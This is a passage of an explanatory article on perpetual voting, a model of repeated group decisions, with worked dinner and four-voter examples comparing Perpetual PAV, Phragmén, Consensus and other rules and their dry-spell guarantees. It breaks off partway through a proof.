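# Perpetual voting: fairness across a series of group decisions, and how it is measured

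## What is perpetual voting, and why not choose the most popular option every time?

Perpetual voting is a model of repeated group decisions in which the same people vote in every round and one option wins each round. The voting rule may take into account who won and lost in earlier rounds, so that a lasting majority does not get its way every time. The model belongs to social choice theory, a field between economics and computer science that studies how a group can combine its members' preferences into one decision.

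Martin Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, introduced the model with five friends who have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. Suppose they go out ten times and each friend approves only restaurants that serve their preferred food. If the most popular option wins each week, French food wins all ten dinners by three votes to two, and the two who prefer Indian food never get their choice. For Lackner, a fair plan would be French food 60% of the time and Indian food 40%, or six French dinners and four Indian ones.

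The ten French dinners result from approval voting (AV), in which every voter marks all the options they find acceptable and the option with the most marks wins. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, but AV ignores earlier results, so the two friends who have lost nine times in a row have no more say in week ten than the three who have won nine times.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2026) points out that even a fixed 51% of voters who always vote alike win every decision. The other 49% can at most break ties between options that the 51% like equally. A minority can also win every time. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) gives the example of a group of friends in which a third are always happy with the same pizza restaurant, while the rest hate pizza but cannot agree on anything else. With nine friends,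 pizza might get three votes and six other restaurants one each. Pizza then wins every week, leaving two thirds of the friends unhappy each time.

Lopsided results can also arise with no bloc at all. Lackner and Maly (2023), in *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting*, give an example with four voters, four rounds and the options a, b, c and d:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Most approvals |
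|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | a | a | b | c, d | a (2) |
| Round 2 | a | a, b, c | d | c | a, c (2 each) |
| Round 3 | a | b, c | a, c | b | a, b, c (2 each) |
| Round 4 | a | b | c | d | a, b, c, d (1 each) |

If ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet, a wins all four rounds. Voter 1 approves every winner, voter 2 approves two of them, voter 3 one and voter 4 none. But three of the four rounds were ties, and the sequence a, c, a, d would have given the voters two, two, one and two wins, with just as many approvals for the winner in each round. Approval voting gives no reason to prefer that sequence because it ignores earlier rounds. Other rules designed for a single decision have the same defect. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) makes this point about majority voting and the Borda count, which awards points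 for an option's position in each voter's ranking.

### The model

A fixed set of n voters faces T rounds. Every round goes through the same steps:

1. The voters receive a list of m options. Both the list and its length may change from one round to the next, and so may the subject: a club can vote on a venue this month and on a treasurer the next.
2. Each voter hands in an approval ballot for that round. Nobody has to vote as they did before.
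3. The rule picks exactly one winner, using the current ballots and the whole history of earlier lists, ballots and winners.
4. If options tie, a fixed order of the options settles the matter.
5. The round joins the history, and the next one begins.

In round t, Cₜ is the list of options, Aₜ(i) is the set of options that voter i approves, and wₜ is the winner. A perpetual voting rule is a function that takes the history of rounds 1 to t − 1, together with Cₜ and the ballots Aₜ(1), …, Aₜ(n), and returns one option wₜ from Cₜ. Approval voting fits this definition but doesn't use the history, whereas most of the alternatives give more weight to voters who have lost often.

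The basic statistic is a voter's satisfaction, the number of rounds so far whose winner the voter approved:

satₜ(i) = the number of rounds s ≤ t in which wₛ belongs to Aₛ(i).

After ten French dinners, three of the friends have a satisfaction of 10 and the other two have 0. After six French and four Indian dinners, the three have 6 and the other two have 4.

Authors differ on whether to allow blank ballots. Lackner requires every voter to approve at least one option in each round, while Chandak and colleagues let a voter approve nothing. Borodin and Lueger also exclude blank ballots, and observe that a voter who approves nothing may be indifferent, like a voter who approves everything. This matters because the satisfaction count treats the first voter as losing every round and the second as winning every round.

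Rules also differ in how much information about future rounds they use. An online rule chooses the winner of round t using only the ballots up to and including round t. A semi-online rule also uses the total number of rounds, T. An offline rule has the ballots from every round before it chooses the first winner. Lackner's original model is online, which suits friends who don't know how many more dinners they will share. If they all know that one of them will move away after the tenth dinner, they can use a semi-online rule. An offline rule would need everyone's ballots for all ten dinners before the first one. It is better suited to a coalition government, one of the uses that Chandak and colleagues suggest, where the parties settle a programme on many issues in one negotiation.

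An online rule in effect treats each round as if it were the last, so cutting a sequence short leaves the earlier winners unchanged, as Borodin and Lueger note. An offline rule can put all four Indian dinners at the end and still arrive at six and four, but an online rule that tries to keep the shares fair has no known end to plan for. Semi-online and offline rules can meet any guarantee that an online rule can, since they can ignore the extra information. The reverse is not true, and much of the research is about which guarantees are still possible when a rule has less information.

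### What the model adds to older kinds of election

If a group is split between a French and an Indian restaurant and votes only once, one side must lose outright. Over a series of votes, the group can divide the rounds between the two sides. Lackner stresses that this works even when every decision is contested and no compromise option exists.

Most of the fairness ideas in perpetual voting come from elections to committees and parliaments, which divide up seats. In the usual committee model, voters fill in one ballot, the rule selects several candidates together, and each candidate can win only once. In perpetual voting, the same option can win repeatedly, the ballots can change, and the rule may have to choose one winner before the next ballots exist. Two voters who want the same thing this week may also want opposite things next week. Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026) explain in *Proportional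 Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* that one therefore has to track both agreement and representation from round to round.

The two models coincide only when the options and ballots stay the same in every round. Each round is then like a seat in parliament, and each option is like a party that can win several seats. The dinner example fits this case, with ten seats, two parties, and a 60 to 40 split. Its obvious fair answer makes it a good introduction, but also makes the problem look easier than it is. When tastes and options change between rounds, even defining a fair share takes some work.

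Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh (2023), in *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting*, place perpetual voting in a wider family of models that includes electing a whole committee in each period. Their example is a scientific association that renews a third of its council every year. A member who likes none of this year's winners may still have a good representative from an earlier year, and a group too small to hold a seat permanently might get one every few years. Many recent papers use "temporal voting" where Lackner uses "perpetual voting". Borodin and Lueger treat the two as essentially the same framework, although work under the newer name more often includes offline rules.

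### Why share decisions over time?

Supporters of perpetual voting give two reasons for it, and the older one is fairness to minorities. In *The Tyranny of the Majority*, a 1994 talk that builds on James Madison, the civil rights lawyer Lani Guinier argued that majority rule is fair as long as majorities shift, because today's winners then have reason to treat the losers well, since they may need the same treatment tomorrow. A majority that is sure of its position has no such reason. Guinier was thinking of Phillips County, Arkansas, where voting followed racial lines and no Black candidate had won a county-wide election in the twentieth century, though Black voters made up 44% of the electorate. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues similarly from a theory of power that members of a persistent minority suffer political inequality even when every vote has the same formal weight.

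Guinier also described reading a children's magazine with her four-year-old son. It showed six children choosing a game: four wanted to play tag and two wanted hide-and-seek. Her son said they would play both, tag first and then hide-and-seek. This is a simple example of perpetual voting, but if the children kept alternating, the two who prefer hide-and-seek would get their choice half the time despite being only a third of the group. Lackner and his co-authors want each group's share of the decisions to be proportional to its size, which here means playing tag two times out of three. Lackner and Maly defend proportionality as a compromise between majority decisions, which can ignore minorities, and consensus, which can give single individuals too much power.

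Not everyone accepts that limits on majorities make a group more democratic. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, grants that democracies must protect minority rights but warns that special protections for powerful minorities can distort political competition. This warning applies less to perpetual voting than to a veto or extra weight for a region, because a proportional rule doesn't single out a group to favour and gives larger groups a larger share. But the majority in the dinner example still gives up four dinners it would have won, and a defender of majority rule can fairly ask why the other two are entitled to them. Calling the outcome proportional doesn't justify it. The justification has to come from something like Guinier's point about permanence, which is weaker in groups where majorities already change from vote to vote.

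The other reason is that people who lose every vote may stop taking part, and a rule that lets them win occasionally gives them a reason to stay. Lackner adds that if minorities keep voting, the group bases its decisions on fuller information about what its members want. The argument about participation is plausible, but the founding papers mostly assume it. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) cites a book on political participation for the danger that dissatisfied voters drop out, but does not test this itself. Even if they do drop out, a fairer rule would not necessarily increase participation. That would depend on whether they notice the difference, and on whether members of the majority stay as keen once they start to lose.

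### Where the assumptions strain

Satisfaction counts every round equally, whatever is at stake. If the friends who like Indian food win four ordinary Tuesdays but lose the birthday dinner, their satisfaction is still 4. The problem gets worse when the decisions are about different subjects. A university department may use one rule both to hire professors and to choose the date of a party, and a minority could then get its fair number of wins from party dates alone. Lackner acknowledges at the end of the paper that voters may care about some decisions more than others, and sketches a remedy in which the group decides in favour of those for whom the issue is critical and gives those who yielded priority later. The basic model cannot do this because an approval ballot does not record how much a decision matters to the voter.

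Storable votes, an earlier method due to the economist Alessandra Casella, let voters save up votes for the issues they care about most. But Lackner and Maly point out that a minority then gets its fair share only if its members use their votes shrewdly. Intensity of feeling may also be the wrong measure. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people's power over a decision should match their stake in it, and that strong feelings alone do not earn anyone extra power. On their principle, equal voting power is right when stakes are roughly equal, as they are when five friends choose a restaurant but not when a town decides whose street gets the bypass.

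Approval ballots are also all or nothing. A friend who loves French food and likes Italian nearly as much must either approve both, and be counted as fully satisfied with either, or approve only French, and be counted as getting nothing from an Italian dinner. Hazon and colleagues argue that the line between acceptable and unacceptable may fall at a different place for each voter and in each round. They let voters rank the options, and require outcomes to remain proportional wherever that line is drawn. Under this requirement, no rule can always meet one of the stronger guarantees for groups, which offline rules can always meet with approval ballots. Elkind and colleagues discuss another alternative, numerical scores, which give more information than approvals but take voters more effort to provide.

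A related difficulty is that one decision can affect what people want from the next. Someone may like French food but not want it twice in a row, and a department's ideal second appointment may depend on its first. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the issues are not fully separable in many of the uses they propose. An online rule reduces the problem because voters see each result and can adjust their next ballot.

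The assumption with the most serious consequences is that nobody's wishes are harmful. A rule that shares decisions does so for any group with enough approvals, whether its members want Indian food or want to drive somebody out of the club. Under approval voting, a small group with vicious aims loses every round, but perpetual voting is designed to prevent that outcome. Lackner says in a footnote to the paper's recommendation that the case for sharing does not necessarily carry over to high-stakes politics, particularly where there are "extremist opinions that are harmful to society". Lackner and Maly likewise recommend the approach for groups that value participation highly and contain no extreme views, such as colleagues who need a meeting time or volunteers planning a sports club's party. The model takes the list of options as given, so a group outside those limits could remove harmful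 options before each vote. But whoever draws up the list would then have a power over the outcome that is not reflected in any count of satisfaction.

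## How do the voting rules use the record of past rounds?

A perpetual voting rule may use the history in any way, but most of the proposed rules reduce it to one number per voter and update that number after every round. The number can be a weight, which makes a neglected voter's approvals count for more, or a load, which records the voter's share of the burden of past decisions. Lackner proposed eight online rules together with the model, and Lackner and Maly later added a ninth, Perpetual Phragmén.

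The dinner example, in which three people want French food and two want Indian, shows many of the differences between the rules. French food wins ties because it comes first alphabetically.

### Weighted approval methods

The most direct way to help voters who have lost is to give their approvals more weight. In a weighted approval method, voter i has a weight αₜ(i) in round t, and everyone starts with α₁(i) = 1. An option's score is the total weight of the voters who approve it:

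scoreₜ(c) = the sum of αₜ(i) over all voters i with c in Aₜ(i).

The option with the highest score wins, and the rule then computes the weights for the next round. If the two friends who want Indian food each have a weight of 2 and the three who want French food each have a weight of 1, Indian food wins by 4 to 3.

Papers define the weights differently. In Lackner's original definition, a voter's new weight depends only on their old weight and whether they approved the last winner. Lackner and Maly allow the weight to be any function of the voter and the history. Borodin and Lueger let voters start with different weights and treat negative weights as zero when adding up the scores.

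Lackner and Maly also define two smaller families that are easy to explain to voters. In a win-based method, a voter's weight changes only after a win:

αₜ₊₁(i) = g(αₜ(i)) if voter i approved wₜ, and αₜ(i) otherwise, where 0 < g(x) ≤ x.

In a loss-based method, it changes only after a loss:

αₜ₊₁(i) = f(αₜ(i)) if voter i did not approve wₜ, and αₜ(i) otherwise, where f(x) ≥ x.

A list of numbers G(0), G(1), G(2), … fully describes a win-based or loss-based method. G(k) is the weight of a voter who has won k rounds in a win-based method, or lost k rounds in a loss-based one. Voters can work out their own weight without knowing anyone else's results.

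AV keeps every weight at 1 and is the only rule that belongs to both families.

Win-based methods require g(x) > 0 because their weights never go up, so a voter whose weight reached zero would never count again. Borodin and Lueger study a rule called GreedyJR, in which a voter's weight drops from 1 to 0 at the first win. This puts GreedyJR outside Lackner and Maly's win-based family, but it fits Borodin and Lueger's broader definition.

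### Rules that count wins

Perpetual PAV takes its name from Proportional Approval Voting, a rule for electing committees that goes back to the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele in 1895. A voter's weight is

αₜ₊₁(i) = 1 / (satₜ(i) + 1),

which is 1 before the first win, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The same rule in win-based form is g(x) = x/(x + 1). Thiele's idea was to value a voter's first win at 1, the second at 1/2 and the third at 1/3, so the weight is the value of the voter's next win. The offline version of PAV looks for the best total over all rounds together, while Perpetual PAV takes the largest gain available in the current round.

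French food wins the first dinner by 3 to 2. Each weight in the French camp then falls to 1/2, so Indian food wins the second dinner by 2 to 1.5. French food wins the third by 1.5 to 1. Before the fourth dinner, the French camp has three weights of 1/3 and the Indian camp has two weights of 1/2. Both camps total 1, and the tie goes to French food. Indian food then wins the fifth dinner by 1 to 0.75.

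Perpetual Equality reduces the weights of winners much faster:

αₜ₊₁(i) = n^(−satₜ(i)).

With five voters, the weights are 1, 1/5, 1/25 and so on. One voter with a satisfaction of s outweighs the other n − 1 voters together if each has s + 1. The rule therefore picks the option with the most support among the least satisfied voters, and better-served voters only break ties. Lackner adapted it from a committee rule that Chamberlin and Courant proposed in 1983. In the dinner example, the size of the camps matters only when both have had the same number of wins. French food wins the first dinner by 3 to 2, Indian food wins the second by 2 to 0.6, and the two cuisines alternate after that.

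Perpetual Nash also counts wins, but it multiplies them across voters, while the other rules add. In *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings* (2017), Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer aimed to maximise long-term Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities. For the same total number of wins, this product is higher when the wins are spread more evenly. Two voters with three wins each give 3 × 3 = 9, while five wins for one and one for the other give 5 × 1 = 5. Finding the best product over a whole sequence would require knowing the future, so they studied greedy rules, which choose the best option for the current round without looking ahead.

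Freeman and colleagues use numerical valuations, while Lackner adapts the greedy approach to approval ballots by using a voter's satisfaction as their utility. For each option c, the rule multiplies together the satisfaction every voter would have if c won, then picks the option with the largest product. A voter with no wins would make the product zero, so the rule replaces a satisfaction of 0 with a tiny positive number such as n^(−n). After French, Indian and French dinners, the three voters in the French camp each have a satisfaction of 2 and the two in the Indian camp each have 1. Another French dinner would give 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 27, and an Indian one 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. Indian food therefore wins the fourth dinner, whereas Perpetual PAV gave a tie.

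Perpetual Nash behaves like a win-based method, although Lackner lists it outside the weighted approval methods. The rule picks the alternative that gives the largest product of the voters' satisfactions. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and a win for a voter with satisfaction s ≥ 1 increases the sum by ln((s + 1)/s). Picking the largest product is therefore the same as giving voters a weight of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 after one win, ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41 after two and ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29 after three, with a much larger weight before the first win. These weights shrink in much the same way as those of Perpetual PAV.

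### Rules that count losses

Perpetual Unit-Cost rests on the idea that winners pay a cost of 1 and everyone then gains 1. The two amounts cancel for a winner, so only losers see a change:

αₜ₊₁(i) = αₜ(i) + 1 if voter i did not approve wₜ, and αₜ(i) otherwise.

A voter's weight is thus 1 plus the number of rounds they have lost. In the dinner example, this gives the same winners as Perpetual PAV, because each camp's losses are the other camp's wins. Unit-Cost compares 3 × (1 + Indian wins) with 2 × (1 + French wins), and dividing both sides by the product of the two brackets gives Perpetual PAV's comparison.

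The two rules can choose different winners when there is a third cuisine. Suppose one member of the Indian camp always wants Thai food instead, and ties still go by the alphabet. Both rules choose French food three times and then Indian. Under Perpetual PAV, Thai food wins the fifth dinner, because its supporter still has a weight of 1 and the French camp's three weights of 1/4 add up to only 0.75. Under Unit-Cost, French food wins the fifth dinner, because losing the fourth raised the weight of each of the camp's three members to 2, and their total of 6 is more than the Thai supporter's 5.

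Perpetual Reset adds the same amount after a loss but wipes out everything a voter has built up as soon as they win:

αₜ₊₁(i) = αₜ(i) + 1 if voter i did not approve wₜ, and 1 otherwise.

A voter's weight is therefore 1 plus the length of their current losing streak, regardless of how often they won before it. Since both wins and losses can change the weight, the rule is neither win-based nor loss-based. In their 2021 preprint, Lackner and Maly call this more general kind of rule a basic weighted approval method.

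French food wins the first dinner by 3 to 2. The two voters in the Indian camp then each have a weight of 2, so Indian food wins the second dinner by 4 to 3. Their weights return to 1 and the French camp's three weights rise to 2, so French food wins the third by 6 to 2. The weights are now the same as after the first dinner, so the cuisines keep alternating and each wins five of the ten dinners.

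### Perpetual Quota

Perpetual Quota compares what each voter has received with an estimate of their fair share. A voter's support in a round is the largest share of the electorate that approves a single option the voter also approves, and their quota quₜ(i) is the sum of their support over all rounds so far. The weight in the next round is the shortfall:

αₜ₊₁(i) = max(0, quₜ₊₁(i) − satₜ(i)).

A voter who is ahead of their quota gets a weight of zero. Each member of the French camp has a support of 0.6 at every dinner, and each member of the Indian camp 0.4, so the weights are as follows:

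| Dinner | French weight | Indian weight | French score | Indian score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 | French |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | Indian |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 | French |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | French (tie) |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Indian |

After five dinners, both camps have exactly their quota, three wins and two, and the same five results follow again.

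The quota in the formula includes the current round, so nobody can know their weight until everyone has voted. Perpetual Quota is therefore not a weighted approval method under Lackner's definition. Two voters with identical records can also have different weights. If one of them approves an option that four of the five voters approve, and the other approves only an option that nobody else does, this round adds 0.8 to the first voter's quota and 0.2 to the second's.

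### Perpetual Consensus

Unit-Cost subtracts 1 from the weight of each winning voter, however many winners there are. Perpetual Consensus instead subtracts a fixed total of n, the number of voters, divided equally among the winners. Each winner loses 1 if all n voters win, 2 if half of them win, and n if only one wins. After every round, each voter also gains 1, whether they won or lost.

Weights can become negative, and only voters with a positive weight count towards the scores or pay for a decision. In round t, N⁺ is the set of voters who approve the winner wₜ and have a positive weight, and |N⁺| is the number of voters in that set. The new weights are

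αₜ₊₁(i) = αₜ(i) + 1 − n/|N⁺| if voter i is in N⁺, and αₜ(i) + 1 otherwise.

Each round subtracts a total of n from the winners' weights and adds a total of n across all voters, so the weights always add up to n. At least one voter therefore always has a positive weight. As long as nobody submits a blank ballot, some option has a positive score, so the winning option has at least one supporter with a positive weight from which to subtract the n.

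Five friends share a price of 5 for each dinner. The French camp pays 5/3 per person when it wins, and the Indian camp pays 5/2. These are the weights before each dinner:

| Dinner | French weight | Indian weight | French score | Indian score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | French |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Indian |
| 3 | 4/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | French |
| 4 | 2/3 | 3/2 | 2 | 3 | Indian |
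| 5 | 5/3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | French |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | French |

After the first dinner, for example, the weight of each member of the French camp goes from 1 to 1 + 1 − 5/3 = 1/3, and the weight of each member of the Indian camp goes from 1 to 2. After five dinners, every weight is back at 1, so the cycle of French, Indian, French, Indian, French starts again. Ten dinners therefore include six French and four Indian.

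The cycle is easier to follow if each camp has one account and the scores are divided by 5. The French camp starts with 0.6 and the Indian camp with 0.4. Each camp receives that amount again after every dinner and loses 1 for each dinner it wins, so the French account runs 0.6, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 1 and back to 0.6. A method derived from the philosopher Gottlob Frege's proposal for an election law uses the same accounts to assign parliamentary seats to parties. Lackner and Maly prove in their preprint that this method picks the same winners as Perpetual Consensus whenever voters each approve one option and never change their ballots.

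No weight falls below zero in the dinner example, but weights can if all five friends want different food. The first winner gains the usual 1 but takes the full deduction of 5 alone, so their weight goes from 1 to −3. Their ballot then has no effect for four rounds, while their weight climbs back to 1 and the other four friends win one dinner each. A voter with a weight of zero or less can still approve the winner. The win then adds to their satisfaction, and their weight rises by the usual 1 with no deduction.

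Lackner and Maly divide all the weights by n in their 2023 paper, so that voters start at 1/n and a decision reduces the weights by 1 in total. Their printed formula subtracts weight from every supporter of the winner, including those without a positive weight, so the total subtracted would exceed 1 whenever there are such supporters. Lackner's original formula subtracts weight only from supporters with a positive weight. It matches the verbal description in both papers, and *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* also uses it.

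### Perpetual Phragmén

The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén published a method for electing members of parliament in 1894, and Lackner and Maly turned it into a perpetual voting rule. Each voter's load starts at 0. Every decision adds a load of 1, which the rule divides among voters who approve the winner. The rule chooses the winner and the voters who share this load so that the highest total load among those voters is as low as possible.

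Let xᵢ be the current load of voter i. For a set S of voters who all approve option c, the loads would be equal after the decision if each member ended up with

(1 + the sum of xᵢ over all i in S) / |S|.

The score of c is the smallest value of this expression over all non-empty sets S of c's supporters. The option with the lowest score wins. Each voter in the set S that produced the winning score gets that score as their new load, and all other loads stay the same.

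Chandak and colleagues compare the calculation to pouring one unit of water over bars whose heights are the supporters' loads. The water collects above the lowest bars, and its level is the option's score. A supporter whose load is already above that level takes on no extra load if the option wins. This can happen in perpetual voting because the option may not have existed in earlier rounds. In Phragmén's original setting, all the candidates are available from the start, so the rule would have elected a candidate before any supporter's load exceeded that candidate's score.

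Checking every possible set S would take far too long, since 20 supporters form more than a million sets. Lackner and Maly's preprint gives a shortcut:

1. For each option, sort its supporters from the lowest load to the highest.
2. Start with the first supporter alone and add the others one at a time, calculating the shared load after each addition.
3. Keep the smallest result as the option's score.
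4. Compare the scores of all the options.

The shortcut works because the best set always consists of the supporters with the lowest loads. If it left out a supporter with a lower load than one of its members, swapping the two would reduce the shared load. Suppose an option has three supporters with loads of 0, 0.2 and 0.9. The first alone would have a load of 1, the first two would have 0.6 each, and all three would have 0.7 each. The score is 0.6, and the third supporter's load stays at 0.9. With n supporters, the rule needs only n such calculations instead of 2ⁿ − 1, so it runs in polynomial time.

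At the first dinner, French food has a score of 1/3 and Indian food 1/2. French food wins because it has the lower score, and each of its supporters takes on a load of 1/3. Indian food wins the second dinner with a score of 1/2 to French food's 2/3, and French food wins the third with 2/3 to Indian food's 1. At the fourth dinner both score 1, and the tie goes to French food. Indian food wins the fifth with 1 to French food's 4/3. Everyone then has a load of 1, and the pattern repeats.

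Over ten dinners, with F for French and I for Indian, the nine rules choose the following winners:

| Rules | Dinners 1 to 5 | Dinners 6 to 10 | French to Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV | F F F F F | F F F F F | 10 to 0 |
| PAV, Unit-Cost, Quota, Phragmén | F I F F I | F I F F I | 6 to 4 |
| Consensus, Nash | F I F I F | F I F I F | 6 to 4 |
| Reset, Equality | F I F I F | I F I F I | 5 to 5 |

PAV, Unit-Cost, Quota and Phragmén produce ties at the fourth and ninth dinners. If those ties were broken in favor of Indian food instead, the four rules would choose the same sequence as Consensus and Nash.

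### When preferences change

In the dinner example, the members of a camp always win and lose together, so the example doesn't show much of what Phragmén does. Lackner and Maly illustrate the rule with the four voters from the introduction, whose ballots change every round.

In round 1, voters 1 and 2 approve a, voter 3 approves b, and voter 4 approves c and d. Option a wins because its two supporters would each carry a load of 1/2, while any other option would put a load of 1 on a single voter.

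In round 2, options a and c have two supporters each. Voters 1 and 2 support a again and already carry 1/2 each, so choosing a would raise each of them to 1. Voters 2 and 4 support c and carry 1/2 and 0, so choosing c would bring each of them to (1 + 1/2 + 0)/2 = 3/4, which is lower, and c wins.

In round 3, a, b and c each have two supporters. If a won, voters 1 and 3 would each have a load of 3/4; if b won, voters 2 and 4 would each have 5/4; and if c won, voters 2 and 3 would each have 7/8. Option a wins because it gives the lowest load, and all four voters now have a load of 3/4. In round 4, each voter approves a different option, so all four options have a score of 7/4, and a wins the tie-break.

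| After round | Winner | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | c | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 3 | a | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | a (tie) | 7/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Voters with equal loads can differ in satisfaction. After three rounds, all the loads are equal, but voters 1 and 2 have approved two winners each and voters 3 and 4 only one. Voter 1 took on 1/2 in the first round and 1/4 in the third, while voter 3 took on 3/4 in a single round. Because the loads are equal, the fixed order of options decides round 4. With alphabetical order, the voters finish with three, two, one and one wins. Breaking the tie in favour of d would have produced the more even sequence from the introduction.

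### How Consensus and Phragmén split the cost

Both rules put a fixed price on each decision and charge it to voters who approve the winner. As Lackner and Maly explain, Consensus divides the price equally, whereas Phragmén charges less to voters who already carry a high load. The four-voter example shows the difference. With four voters, Consensus charges 4 per decision, and these are the weights before each round:

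| Round | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | a |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | c (tie with d) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | a (tie with c) |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | b (tie with c) |

Consensus picks the same first three winners as Phragmén but divides the burden for them differently among the voters. In round 2, voters 2 and 4 both approve c. Phragmén adds a quarter of the new load to voter 2 and three quarters to voter 4, which brings them to the same total load. Consensus subtracts nothing from voter 2, whose weight is 0, so the full amount is subtracted from voter 4, whose weight drops to −1.

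In round 3, voters 1 and 3 approve the winner. Consensus subtracts 2 from each of their weights, although voter 3 has three times the weight of voter 1. Phragmén again splits the load, giving one quarter to voter 1, who already had some, and three quarters to voter 3, who had none. In round 4, Phragmén treats all four voters alike, while Consensus gives voters 2 and 3 a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 0. Consensus produces a tie, which goes to b, so voter 2 ends up with three wins.

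### Why Phragmén has no weights

Lackner and Maly prove in their preprint that no weighted approval method, however complicated its weights, can reproduce Perpetual Phragmén. This rules out replacing the loads with weights, for instance by giving each voter a weight that shrinks as their load grows.

The proof uses seven voters. In each of the first two rounds, voters 1, 2 and 3 approve a, voters 4, 5 and 6 approve b, and voter 7 approves c. Option a wins the first round and b the second, so voters 1 to 6 have a load of 1/3 each and voter 7 has none. If suitable weights existed, they would have to produce the right result for any ballots in round 3. The proof considers three possibilities:

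1. Voters 1 to 6 each approve a different option, and voter 7 approves all six. Every option has a score of (1 + 1/3 + 0)/2 = 2/3. For a weighted method to tie them too, voters 1 to 6 must all have the same weight, x. Let voter 7 have weight y.
2. Voters 1 and 2 approve a, and each of the others approves an option of their own. Option a has a score of (1 + 2/3)/2 = 5/6, which beats voter 7's option with a score of 1. For a to win in a weighted method, 2x must be larger than y.
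3. Voters 1, 2 and 3 approve a, voters 4 and 5 approve b, and voters 6 and 7 approve c. Options a and c tie with a score of 2/3, ahead of b with 5/6. A tie in a weighted method requires 3x = x + y, so 2x must equal y.

The last two requirements contradict each other. In a weighted method, a voter adds the same amount to an option's score no matter who else approves it, but under Phragmén, a voter's effect depends on the option's other supporters. Voter 7 counts for less than two of the loaded voters as an option's only supporter, but for exactly as much as two of them when a loaded voter also supports the option.

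### Rounds on which everyone agrees

The rules also differ in how they record a decision that nobody disputes. Lackner argues that such decisions should have no effect on later ones, because otherwise whoever draws up the agenda could steer the other outcomes by adding uncontroversial items.

Under AV and Unit-Cost, a unanimous round leaves all the weights unchanged. Equality divides every weight by n, so the ratios between them stay the same. Under Quota, each voter gains 1 in both quota and satisfaction, and the two cancel.

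Under Perpetual PAV, a unanimous decision reduces the advantage of voters who have won less often. Suppose three voters always approve a and one always approves b. The winners of the first four rounds are a, a, a and b. If the group first takes a unanimous decision on something else, a wins all of the next four rounds, the last by a total weight of 3/5 to 1/2. Under Reset, a unanimous round sets everyone's weight back to 1, so a voter who has just lost several rounds in a row loses the priority they had built up.

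Phragmén may assign most or all of a decision's load to the voters who have received least. For example, suppose two voters disagree in the first round, and the first voter wins and takes on a load of 1. If both then agree on a decision, the second voter takes on its entire load, because that brings them level at 1. The next round on which they disagree is a tie instead of a certain win for the second voter.

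A unanimous round can change later decisions under Consensus, although Lackner counts it among the rules that such rounds do not affect. The proof in the preprint relies on every voter's weight falling by 1 and then rising by 1, which happens only while all the weights are positive. In the example, each member of the Indian camp has a weight of 0 after four dinners. If all five friends then agree on an Italian restaurant, the deduction comes only from the French camp's weights, and everyone's weight returns to 1. The next two dinners are French and then Indian, whereas both would have been French without the Italian dinner.

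## How long, and how often, can a single voter lose?

Most of the rules described so far help voters who have lost, but some can still leave one person losing indefinitely. A dry spell is a run of consecutive rounds in which a voter approves none of the winners. A rule has a dry spell guarantee of d(n) if no voter in a group of n can have a dry spell lasting d(n) rounds, whatever the ballots. The guarantee may depend on the number of voters, but not on the number of rounds or options. Lackner proposed such guarantees as a reason to keep voting, since everyone can count on a win within a known number of rounds.

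*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* measures a dry spell from one win to the next, which gives a figure one higher than Lackner's definition. A voter who loses three rounds between two wins has a dry spell of 3 under Lackner's definition and 4 under the other.

In the dinner example, the two friends who want Indian food have a dry spell of 10 dinners under approval voting (AV). Under Perpetual Consensus, their longest dry spell is 2, when they lose the fifth and sixth dinners. Under Perpetual Reset it is 1, but the two friends get more than their proportional share, so a short dry spell doesn't guarantee proportional shares.

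### Rules that limit the wait

Three of the nine rules have a dry spell guarantee:

| Rule | Guarantee d(n) | Most losses in a row, 5 voters | Most losses in a row, 20 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 2n − 2 | 7 | 37 |
| Phragmén | 2n − 1 | 8 | 38 |
| Consensus | at most (n² + 3n)/4 | at most 9 | at most 114 |

The first two guarantees are tight, so dry spells one round shorter can happen. These are worst cases, much longer than any dry spell in the dinner example. Even so, under Reset or Phragmén, a member of a 20-person committee that makes one decision a month could go more than three years without a win. A guarantee that long seems unlikely to keep many people voting.

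The Phragmén guarantee, which Lackner and Maly proved, holds because two voters' loads never differ by more than 1, as long as nobody submits a blank ballot. Suppose the lowest load before a round is x. The voter with that load approves some option, and taking on the whole load for that option would bring them to x + 1. Phragmén picks the winner that gives the lowest load, so anyone who takes on load in this round ends up with at most x + 1.

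Now suppose that a voter with load a loses 2n − 1 rounds in a row:

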